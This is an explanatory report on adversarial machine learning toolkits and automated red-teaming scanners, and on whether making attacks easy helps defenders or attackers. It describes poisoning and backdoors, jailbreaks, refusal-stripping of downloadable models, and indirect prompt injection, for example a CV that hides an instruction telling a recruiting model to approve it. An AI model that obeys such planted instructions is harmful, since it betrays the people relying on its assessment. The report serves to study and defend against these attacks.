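# Easy-to-use adversarial machine learning tools: do they help defenders, attackers or both?

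## What the tools do and what makes them easy to use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make machine learning models fail, leak information or misbehave, and of defences against them. For years the field consisted mostly of papers, and anyone who wanted to try an attack had to program it from the description. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have published attack toolkits, free software that lets users run attacks on models without programming them. Almost all the makers say the toolkits are meant for defence, because people who build models cannot tell how easily those models break until somebody tries to break them. But the toolkits work just as well for people who have no permission to attack a model. This makes them dual-use (usable for both legitimate and harmful purposes), and critics worry that each time attacks become easier to run, more people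 who could not have managed them before will become attackers. Whether that has happened is hard to establish empirically, and the answer depends first on what exactly the toolkits make easier.

### What it means to attack a model

A machine learning model turns an input into an output using parameters, which are numbers that a training process has fitted to examples. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "stop sign". Nobody wrote the rule that connects the two, and the fitted rule tends to have weak spots that ordinary tests don't reveal. An attack on a model exploits those weak spots. Breaking into the server that runs the model is a separate problem, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves to ordinary cybersecurity.

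In evasion, the best-known kind of attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have made stop signs that a vision system classifies as speed limit signs, and glasses that cause face recognition to misidentify the wearer.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls part of the training data adds or changes examples to make the model worse overall or to plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen error whenever it appears in an input. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning attacks on spam filters, an early target, back to 2008.

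Other attacks extract information from the model. An attacker can send it many queries and study the answers to build a copy (model extraction) or learn about the training data, such as whether a particular person's record was in it (membership inference).

Language models have introduced attacks written in words. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to break the rules its developer set. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model later reads on someone else's behalf.

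### From research libraries to scanners

A few attack libraries existed before the field had a standard one. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib, both from the University of Cagliari, and textfool, a small program that swapped words for synonyms to mislead text classifiers. It also lists CleverHans, which Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot maintained.

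*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives two purposes for the library. Developers can use it to generate altered inputs and train on them, which makes a model harder to fool. Researchers can also use it to test defences with the same attack code. Without shared code, a good score might mean that the model is robust, or only that somebody programmed the attack badly.

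The University of Tübingen's Foolbox followed in July 2017, and its developers took the argument about measurement further. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) defines a model's robustness as the average, over many inputs, of the smallest change that makes the model err. Finding that smallest change exactly is close to impossible in practice, so testers run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. This gives only an upper limit on the true smallest change, because a better attack might need less, and a tester with a single weak attack can badly overestimate a model's robustness. At the time, though, the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to one programming framework. Foolbox put more than 15 of them behind one simple interface. This is the strongest technical reason for packaging attacks, and it applies even to experts,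 who also measure robustness badly when they have too few attacks.

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) present it as a library for defending models, which includes attacks because defences need testing. They intend it for researchers running large experiments and developers deploying secure applications. IBM later donated the project to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. ART has grown broader than its predecessors, and its current documentation covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference for images, tables, audio and video. In *AdvSecureNet*, Catal and Günther (2024) compared seven toolkits as of June 2024 and counted 60 attacks and 37 defences in ART, against 8 attacks and one defence in CleverHans. They also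 found that only ART and their own toolkit were still being actively maintained.

All of these tools are for people who can program. In November 2020, Kenny Song, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, introduced adversarial.js, which runs in a web browser and requires no programming. TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool* describes how the user picks a model, an image, a false label and an attack, then clicks "Generate". Song wanted to raise awareness of the risks, and thought few people understood them partly because the knowledge was in research literature. The tool demonstrates attacks on sample models, and these often fail to produce the label the user chose.

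Microsoft built Counterfit for a different group, professional security testers. It released the command-line program on May 3, 2021 (Mackie, 2021, *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them*), building it on top of ART and TextAttack, a similar library for text. Counterfit added few new attacks. Its main contribution was a way of working, with commands and terms close to those of Metasploit, which security testers already used against computer networks. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Its own staff had started with scripts for attacking individual models and developed them into a tool that could attack many models at scale.

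When chatbots arrived, the older toolkits did not suit them. The newer tools are scanners that send a language model large numbers of hostile prompts and score the replies. One of the first was garak, from the chip company NVIDIA and academic partners. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, complain that testers of language models had to rely on whatever code paper authors happened to publish, and that much of it needed "significant modification" before it would run on another model. Microsoft released its own framework, PyRIT, on February 22, 2024, because Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI. Microsoft (2024) called the release part of a commitment to "democratize securing AI". Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, write that the framework's design "lowers the barrier to entry for conducting adversarial ML attacks" so that security researchers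 can test their models against the latest methods.

Promptfoo is the most commercial of these tools. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo say they started it in 2024 to make it easy for developers to test AI applications, and learned that security worries were the biggest obstacle to releasing them. *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source version while building the technology into its platform for business customers. In ten years, the typical maker of such a tool has changed from a university group to a company that sells the models being tested.

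### One attack, by hand and by library

The textbook attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training adjusts a model's parameters, step by step, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The method keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead, in the direction that makes the loss larger:

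x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, J is the loss and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each of these numbers is positive or negative. The attack multiplies the signs by ε, a small number that the attacker chooses, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. With ε at 0.007, a pixel at 0.500 becomes 0.507 or 0.493.

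Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. In a hypothetical model with 150,000 inputs, about as many as a small colour photograph has, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, no pixel changes by even a hundredth, yet the total moves by 10.5 because all the changes push it in the same direction. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the method to work. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, classified a photograph of a panda.

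The method was built for speed and does not look for the smallest change that would work, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to generate altered inputs quickly and train networks on them, so the textbook attack was part of a defence from the start. In their test on handwritten digits, this training cut a network's error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%.

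Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the programming framework PyTorch, shows what a user without a toolkit has to do. The user loads the model, runs an image through it and computes the loss against the correct label. The framework must then carry the gradient back to the pixels, whereas ordinary training needs it only for the parameters. After that come the formula, a correction for any pixel pushed outside the valid range, some rescaling before and after, and a second run to see whether the answer has changed. None of this is long, but it assumes that the user knows what a loss and a gradient are and can find their way around the framework. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the tutorial's classifier does as follows:

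| ε (largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1) | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 77.93% |
| 0.20 | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 16.54% |

Guessing would get about 10% right. The alterations start to become visible at around 0.15, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to use smaller ones, which do less damage.

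CleverHans does the calculation in a single function call, which takes a model, an image and a value for ε and returns the altered image. With Foolbox, the user doesn't have to choose ε, because the tool searches for the smallest value at which the attack succeeds.

A toolkit saves a beginner only a few hours on this attack, the simplest one. The attack function in Inkawhich's tutorial has four working lines, and anyone able to load a model in PyTorch could probably write them. The toolkit saves much more time, perhaps weeks, on an advanced attack such as the Carlini-Wagner method, which CleverHans also includes. That method runs an optimisation inside a search and has several settings that affect one another, so it is hard to program correctly from the paper. Yet the library call for it looks nearly the same as the call for the simple attack.

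### Knowledge, time, money and access

In this report, a tool is easy to use if a person needs little knowledge, time and money to get a working result. A tool can lower one of these requirements without lowering the others. An attack also requires access to the target, and that requirement does not change in the same way as the other three.

Toolkits make the most difference by reducing how much their users need to know. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and a toolkit lets users choose from a list of some of the published methods. Counterfit lets a security tester run attacks with default or random settings and hides the model's inner workings. Derczynski and colleagues want garak to let "non-experts" check a model quickly for specific weaknesses.

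Users still need some knowledge, above all to judge the results. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from February 2026, demonstrates this with Promptfoo. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's consent.) The security consultancy built a deliberately weak chatbot and used Promptfoo to test it, with one language model writing the attacks and another grading the chatbot's replies. The grader reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the tests, but a manual check found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. The size of that change implies that there were only 15 tests, so the result is weak evidence of Promptfoo's general accuracy. Still, a user who could not read the replies critically would have believed the wrong figure. Microsoft similarly warns that PyRIT adds to a tester's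 expertise and does not replace manual work.

Language models also took less knowledge to attack even before these tools existed, because a person can attack a chatbot by typing. Derczynski and colleagues observe that anybody with an internet connection and a good command of language is a potential attacker. The scanners mostly increase the number of attacks a person can try.

That makes time the more important saving for this group of tools. In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's testers generated several thousand hostile prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from the same team, credits PyRIT with a major shift from fully manual probing to testing with automated support. Both accounts come from the tool's makers and neither includes a controlled comparison, but a program can clearly send several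 thousand prompts faster than a person can type them. Volume also matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that fails repeatedly may still succeed on a later try, so automated repetition helps whoever has the resources to keep trying.

The toolkits are free, and attacks on image classifiers cost almost nothing to run. Catal and Günther timed the fast gradient sign method on the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, and six toolkits took between 0.19 and 0.82 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A stronger attack that repeats the step 20 times took between 3 and 11 minutes. Scanning a language model can cost more, because the tester may have to pay for all the text that the attacking model, the grading model and the target process. NVISO lists the available budget among the factors that determine which strategies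 a tester can use, and cites research in which one multi-step technique needed an average of 16.2 attempts per success against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Toolkits don't reduce this cost, and may increase it by making large runs convenient.

Toolkits mostly do not give an attacker access to the target system. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model may use: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the model's source code or the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query it. No toolkit supplies any of them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker must have the model itself, including its parameters, to compute the gradient the method needs. A bank does not publish its fraud detector's parameters, and knowing how to use CleverHans does not help an attacker get them.

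Toolkits can reduce how much access an attack requires. Foolbox sorts its attacks by this measure. Some need gradients, others only the model's confidence scores, and a few only the final decision, which any user of a service can see. Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) say that *Advbox*, a toolkit from the Chinese internet company Baidu, supports such black-box attacks on models that companies rent out online. Nicolae and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which the attacker prepares the altered input on a substitute model, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. Even so, the attacker has to get that input in front of the real target. For a camera on a road, this means making a physical object that still fools it in rain and from an angle, which is much harder than changing pixels in a file.

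Access is hardly an obstacle with public chatbots, since they are offered for people to use, but testers need permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for its managed testing service, tells customers to submit only what they own or have express authority to test. Whether such rules stop unauthorized testing is a separate question from what the software can do.

Easier tools could plausibly lead to more misuse, meaning use against a system or person without authority and with harm intended or likely. The effect should be strongest where lack of knowledge was the main obstacle and access is open to all. A better interface changes little where access was the obstacle. Many of the dramatic examples in the literature, including the road signs and the fraud detectors, are cases where access is hard.

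### Three classes of tool

Public debate about "AI attack tools" often mixes up quite different kinds of software. The toolkits above attack models, so any harm comes from the model's errors, leaks or rule violations.

Other programs take a model that anyone can download and remove its refusals, so that it no longer declines harmful requests. This is an unusual kind of attack on a model, because the attacker already has complete control of the copy and does not need to deceive a system that somebody else runs. Once one person has done the work, thousands can use the refusal-stripped model without any skill in adversarial machine learning.

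Offensive security tools such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike attack computer networks. Their makers built them to test a network's defences, and the machines on it need not run any AI. They are easy to confuse with adversarial machine learning tools because Microsoft modelled Counterfit's commands on Metasploit, and Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to both Metasploit and Nmap, a program that maps the machines on a network. AI hacking frameworks add to the confusion because they have AI in the name, but they use AI agents to plan and carry out attacks on networks.

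Network tools are a useful comparison because far more data exist about them than about attacks on models. They have been free or cheap for much longer, and investigators have recorded criminals' use of them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a successful attack on a network gives the intruder something to sell or hold to ransom, while a misread image is worth nothing to an attacker unless some system acts on the mistake. Criminals may therefore adopt easy network tools widely but make little use of adversarial machine learning tools that are just as simple to run.

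## The arguments for and against making attacks easy

Supporters and critics of easy attack toolkits mostly agree on what the software does, but they disagree about who will use it, what those users would have done without it, and whether defenders can fix the weaknesses it exposes.

### The case for easy tools

The case for easy tools comes largely from computer security, and it starts with the argument that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. Programmers call this Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the security profession came to depend on outsiders. Companies pay strangers who report flaws, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds public contests in which anyone may try to break a proposed encryption method. The paper is about openness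 in AI generally, not attack toolkits, but the same reasoning applies to them because more people can test a model if they don't have to program the attacks themselves.

It is unclear whether easier tools lead more people to test their models. Microsoft, which makes Counterfit, said in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) that organisations from startups to governments had "heavily downloaded" the tool. But a download doesn't show whether anyone went on to test a model, or whose model they tested. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

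More testers are of little use if their results can't be compared, so the argument for easy tools also depends on reproducible evaluation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning conferences later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. Researchers responded with public leaderboards and common frameworks that came with the attacks already programmed and configured. Shared attack code can itself be faulty, a problem that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) addresses. Its project, AttackBench, ranks implementations of attacks by how well they expose a model's worst weaknesses.

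This is a good argument for shared attack code but a weaker one for code that a beginner can use, because experts designed the adaptive attacks, and a standard attack from a library could easily have missed what they found. The gap between expert and standard attacks is wider for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that people working by hand still find stronger attacks on these models than automated methods do. They add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so a second tester may test a different system from the first.

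Supporters also expect easy tools to bring faster fixes, since a working attack is harder to ignore than a warning. Hall and colleagues give an example from data privacy. Experts had long doubted that removing names from a dataset made it anonymous, but companies and governments kept releasing such data and changed their practices only after researchers identified real people in it.

Defenders of machine learning models have another reason to want working attacks. In *Securing AI*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observes that defenders of ordinary software can often check for a flaw without exploiting it. This seems less true of models, because organisations adapt them to their own data and an attack that works on one version may fail on another. The surest way to learn whether a model is vulnerable is to attack it, so CSET recommends that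 people who disclose weaknesses try harder to supply working attacks.

Finally, supporters say that withholding tools would leave criminals as the only people skilled at attacks. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers are well informed. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military system should stay secure even after the enemy has obtained it, and Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because flaws exist whether or not anyone has published them.

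Attacks on models can also be easy to write from scratch. In *Hacking AI*, a CSET primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) describes making a common image classifier identify a photograph of a Georgetown University building as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. He produced many versions of the attack in one afternoon, and each took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. But Lohn is a specialist and had an exact copy of the target model. His experience is good evidence that withholding a toolkit would not stop somebody like him, but weak evidence about whether it would stop a beginner.

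### The case against

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, calls the main worry "deskilling", a gradual decline in the knowledge needed to use a technology as ready-made software and how-to manuals appear. To do harm with a technique, a person must know it exists, be able to apply it and have the resources. Hagendorff argues that the scarcity of talent and advanced skills limits abuse. Ready-made software removes that limit, and he assumes that some people will always have malign motives, so he expects the number of potential abusers to grow.

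Hagendorff ranks what researchers can release in eight grades: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. An outsider needs less expertise to reproduce the work at each successive grade. Attack toolkits fall into the last two grades. Most of the methods in them were already public, so the old dispute about secrecy only partly applies.

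Hagendorff's examples come mostly from fake media, such as websites that write false news stories or generate faces. What those tools produce is harmful by itself, whereas an altered image does no damage until it reaches a system that acts on it. The argument that more people will attack because more people are able to is therefore weaker for attack toolkits than for the software he had in mind.

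A developer who publishes code and later regrets it can stop maintaining the code but cannot get it back, because software is easy to copy. DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, sold quickly, and its developers withdrew it shortly after release, but people could still use it through various online platforms.

Staged release is one response to this. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. It looked for misuse along the way and reported "minimal evidence of misuse". Hagendorff doubted that the monitoring was reliable, because it concentrated on online communities and could not detect plans that people kept private. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same and that holding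 the model back was futile.

Supporters of release often generalise from cases like this and say that somebody else will publish anyway. Hagendorff replies that this is possible but not certain, and that researchers who hold back set an example for others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that if every group reasons that its own release makes no difference, all of them release. They think researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to adopt.

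Shevlane and Dafoe give the most systematic account of when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They ask whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many more people publication will prompt to look for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to roll out. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Ready-to-run code extends this zone to less skilled "script kiddies", who run attacks they could not have written. Experts gain less from code, because they can rebuild it from the paper.

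Easy toolkits also help less skilled defenders the most. They do little for a specialist on a large company's security team, but a lot for a small firm that has no specialist. So the dispute over making attacks easy to use, as opposed to publishing them, is mainly about the less skilled people on each side.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason mainly from attacks carried out with AI. For example, they cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Society cannot easily give up that habit. Attack toolkits exploit weaknesses in AI models themselves, so the conclusion applies to them only if those weaknesses are also hard to remove.

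### A model of the attacker's choice

A simple model helps to compare the two arguments. Suppose a person attacks whenever the gain, g, exceeds the cost of the cheapest available method:

attack if g > min(t, a)

Here t is the cost of attacking with the toolkit, including the time it takes to learn, and a is the cost of the best alternative, which could be writing the attack, paying someone for it, or using one of the simple tricks that many real attackers seem to prefer. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 1,000 potential attackers have gains spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. The number who attack is then 1,000 minus the lower of t and a in dollars. Now suppose the toolkit becomes easier to use, and t falls from $900 to $100.

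| Cost of the alternative | Attackers when the toolkit costs $900 | Attackers when the toolkit costs $100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| $500 | 500 | 900 | 400 |
| $150 | 850 | 900 | 50 |
| $50 | 950 | 950 | 0 |

The toolkit's cost falls to the same amount in every row, but the number of attackers it adds ranges from 800 to none. When the alternative costs $150, the 850 people who were already attacking switch to the toolkit because it saves them $50 each. This is substitution, in which people who would have attacked anyway change their method. An investigator would find the toolkit in all 900 cases, but it added only 50 attackers. Counting how often a tool appears in attacks can therefore greatly exaggerate its effect on the number of attackers.

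The alternative will not cost everybody the same. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 are experts who can write the attack for $150, and the other 800 are beginners with no alternative. If the toolkit costs $900, 170 experts and 80 beginners attack. If it costs $100, 180 experts and 720 beginners attack. Almost the whole increase comes from beginners, so a toolkit that experts never needed can still add many attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point when they warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers, such as states that employ their own researchers.

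The saving matters less if attackers must also pay to reach the target. If access costs a further $850 however good the software is, then in the case with no alternative the total cost falls from $1,750 to $950, and the number of attackers rises from none to 50. Assuming that gains are spread evenly favors the critics' argument, because many people would gain nothing from making a classifier misread a photograph and so would not attack however little it cost.

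In another respect, the model understates the harm toolkits could do, because it counts attackers rather than attacks. If scanners let existing attackers try many more prompts or targets, misuse could grow even in the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

### What each side has to show

Critics have to show that, before the toolkit appeared, many people had something to gain from an attack and access to a target, and lacked only the skill. Neither a count of everyone who could now run an attack nor deskilling, as Hagendorff describes it, establishes this, because both concern ability rather than motive or access.

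Supporters of easy-to-use attack tools have to show that the same people could already carry out attacks about as easily without them. Lohn's 20 lines of code show this for programmers who know the field. The case is easier to make for chatbots, because anyone can type a hostile prompt without a toolkit.

Both arguments also depend on what defenders can do with the results. Suppose defenders use the toolkit to find weaknesses and then harden their models, which adds the same amount to the cost of both routes. If attackers have an alternative at $150, hardening that adds $300 reduces their number to 600, compared with 850 before the toolkit became easy to use. Adding anything over $50 would leave defenders better off than they were. If attackers have no alternative, the same $300 leaves 600 of them where there used to be 100, and defenders would have to add more than $800 to be better off.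 These amounts should include only hardening that would not have happened without the toolkit.

Even modest repairs can therefore justify an easy-to-use toolkit if attackers already had an easy method, but otherwise the repairs have to be very good.

### Why models are harder to patch than software

Publishing attacks has the best record in ordinary software, which Shevlane and Dafoe attribute to how flaws are fixed. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

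SQL injection, one of the best-known website flaws, is an example. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database always treat whatever a visitor types as data.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to assess job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as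 one sequence and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside it separates instructions from data, so developers have no boundary to enforce. They can mark the outside text or train the model to favour some instructions over others, but David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever stop prompt injection completely.

The weak spots in image classifiers come from training, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. In the expert workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain that a repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be feasible. They therefore expect companies to be more likely to keep running systems with known flaws. Lohn compares the problem to flaws in computer hardware. He notes that a defence against attackers who limit the average change to each pixel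 may fail against those who limit the largest change to any pixel.

Defenders also cannot prove that a repair will hold. In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often uses methods proved secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Rando and colleagues point out that even the field's standard practice problem, defending against small changes to pixels, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

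One exception is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It is a real defence against membership inference, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Developers can also protect the system around a model that they cannot repair. In Lohn's example, a car misreads a stop sign but brakes anyway because its laser detects crossing traffic. David C recommends that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more powers than the stranger would.

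Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they think security against the worst case has barely improved. A model that resists most attempts takes more effort to attack and will frustrate a beginner who makes only a few, but a toolkit that packages one of the remaining successful methods reduces that effort again.

When security researchers find a software flaw, they usually warn the maker privately, wait for a patch and then publish. A toolkit contains methods that work on many models from many makers, so its developers often have no single company to warn and no patch to wait for, which weakens the analogy with software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no cheap remedy short of giving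 up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Defenders also benefit differently if nobody can remove a weakness. The people who most need to know about it are then those deciding whether to use the model and what to let it do. CSET therefore expects responsibility to shift from vendors to users. Many of these users are not machine learning specialists, which is an argument for tools they can run.

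CSET adds that attacks on models tend to be brittle and have been more useful as warnings than as practical threats. It says that changing light, noisy transmission and extra sensors, among other things, can make them fail. These obstacles affect attacks on cameras much more than attacks on chatbots.

The best figures on what happens after attack code is released are for ordinary software, so they are limited evidence about machine learning models. The harm could be greater for models, because no patch stops the attacks, or smaller, because attackers may have less to gain from a model than from a computer network.

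### Number, share and net harm

Critics who say that easy tools increase misuse may mean that there are more cases of misuse, that misuse makes up a larger share of all use, or that the tools do more harm than good. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Suppose a toolkit has 1,000 users, of whom 100 misuse it. A new interface brings the total to 18,000, of whom 900 misuse it. The number of attackers has risen ninefold, but their share of all users has fallen from 10% to 5%. A survey showing that nearly all users are researchers would be accurate, but it wouldn't address concerns about the 800 additional attackers. If legitimate users instead moved to a better product and the attackers stayed, the attackers' share would rise even though their number hadn't.

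Even the rise in the number of people misusing the toolkit may not mean that misuse has risen overall. If the 800 people were already attacking by other means, the total number of attackers has not changed. To show that a toolkit increases misuse, a study has to count all attacks, including those made without it.

Whether harm exceeds benefit depends on how much damage each user prevents or causes. In the same example, the new interface brings in 16,200 additional legitimate users. If each prevents $100 of damage, the benefit is $1.62 million. If the 800 new misusers would not otherwise have attacked and each causes $3,000 of damage, the harm is $2.4 million, and the toolkit does more harm than good even though the share of misuse has halved. If each causes only $1,000 of damage, the harm is $800,000 and the toolkit does more good than harm. Shevlane and Dafoe compare only effects on security,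 and they stress that publication has other benefits, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which could outweigh a loss of security.

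## What tool makers say about misuse, and whom they call malicious

Makers of attack tools have explained their reasoning in papers, release announcements and interviews. These sources show what the makers intended, what harm they foresaw and which precautions they regard as normal. They are much weaker evidence of what happened after release, because people who give software away seldom learn who ran it or against which systems.

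### What researchers write about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, both positive and negative. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, used these statements to study what adversarial machine learning researchers value. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack", "robust" and "poison", then checked the 154 matches by hand. They kept 91 papers about attacks that interfere with how a model works or defences against such attacks, and 88 of these had an impact statement. Four reviewers divided the papers so that at least two read each one, and settled disagreements by discussion.

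| What the impact statement did | Statements (out of 88) |
|---|---|
| Treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the model is for | 62 |
| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or future plans | 58 |
| Named no negative impact | 43 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Named a security risk | 23 |
| Rejected the view that attackers are bad and defenders good | 8 |
| Considered the ethics of doing the research itself | 5 |

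The most common security worry was that adversaries would use a published attack. At most about a quarter of the statements mentioned this kind of misuse, even though the conference had asked directly about negative outcomes. But the totals combine attack and defence papers, so the share may be higher among papers that introduced a new attack.

Forty-two statements took no position on the morality of attacking. Of the 46 that did, 38 assumed that attackers are in the wrong. Albert and her co-reviewers' conclusions about the field's values hold only if authors wrote what they believed, and the 58 statements that mostly repeated the paper suggest that many authors treated the requirement as a formality. The reviewers also coded all the statements themselves and had their own position, that researchers should build attacks that help people resist harmful systems.

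Research on exploit code (programs that demonstrate or carry out an attack on a particular software flaw) contains even less discussion of misuse. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work on software that writes such code. Of the 71 papers selected from 3,309 publications, five mention misuse or any other ethical concern. The 71 papers describe 67 studies, and anyone can download the tools from 31 of them. Once running, 22 of those tools need no help from the user.

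Five in 71 is 7%, compared with the 26% of NeurIPS statements that named a security risk. The gap doesn't show that exploit researchers care less about harm, because NeurIPS asked its authors about it and most of the venues that published the exploit papers probably did not. Researchers who don't mention misuse may also be worried about it. In 27 of the 67 studies, the authors neither released a tool nor mentioned its availability, and a reader can't tell whether they feared misuse or just hadn't tidied up the code.

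Bui and colleagues advise researchers to package tools so that other people can easily install and run them, and to add safeguards, such as a block that stops a tool from running against public web addresses. These two aims are hard to combine because, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who has the source code can remove the block. Releasing only part of the code would make removing the block harder, but it would also stop other researchers from checking the results.

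### How exploit developers decide what to publish

Interviews can reveal more of developers' reasoning than papers do. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write exploit code in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (USENIX Security 2026). They recruited participants on five continents, all men, through social media, conferences and personal contacts. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers checked many participants' claims of expertise against public records of the flaws they had reported, and some participants demonstrated their code on screen. Developers willing to discuss their work with academics are probably more scrupulous than average, although one participant admitted that he used to sell exploits and had once kept quiet about a flaw in Facebook for about two months because it was useful to him.

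The title of Al Alsadi and colleagues' paper comes from a developer who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill somebody. They interpret the comparison as a way of passing responsibility to the user. Another participant found that harder to do, and distanced himself from the work after a full exploit he had helped write "ended up in the wrong hands" and several organisations suffered. A third described a partial finding in an anonymous online community, where another member turned it into a working attack and, by his account, briefly knocked out a large company's servers. These stories are the closest the interviews come to evidence of effects. They show that this kind of misuse can happen, but 16 people's recollections are not enough to establish how often.

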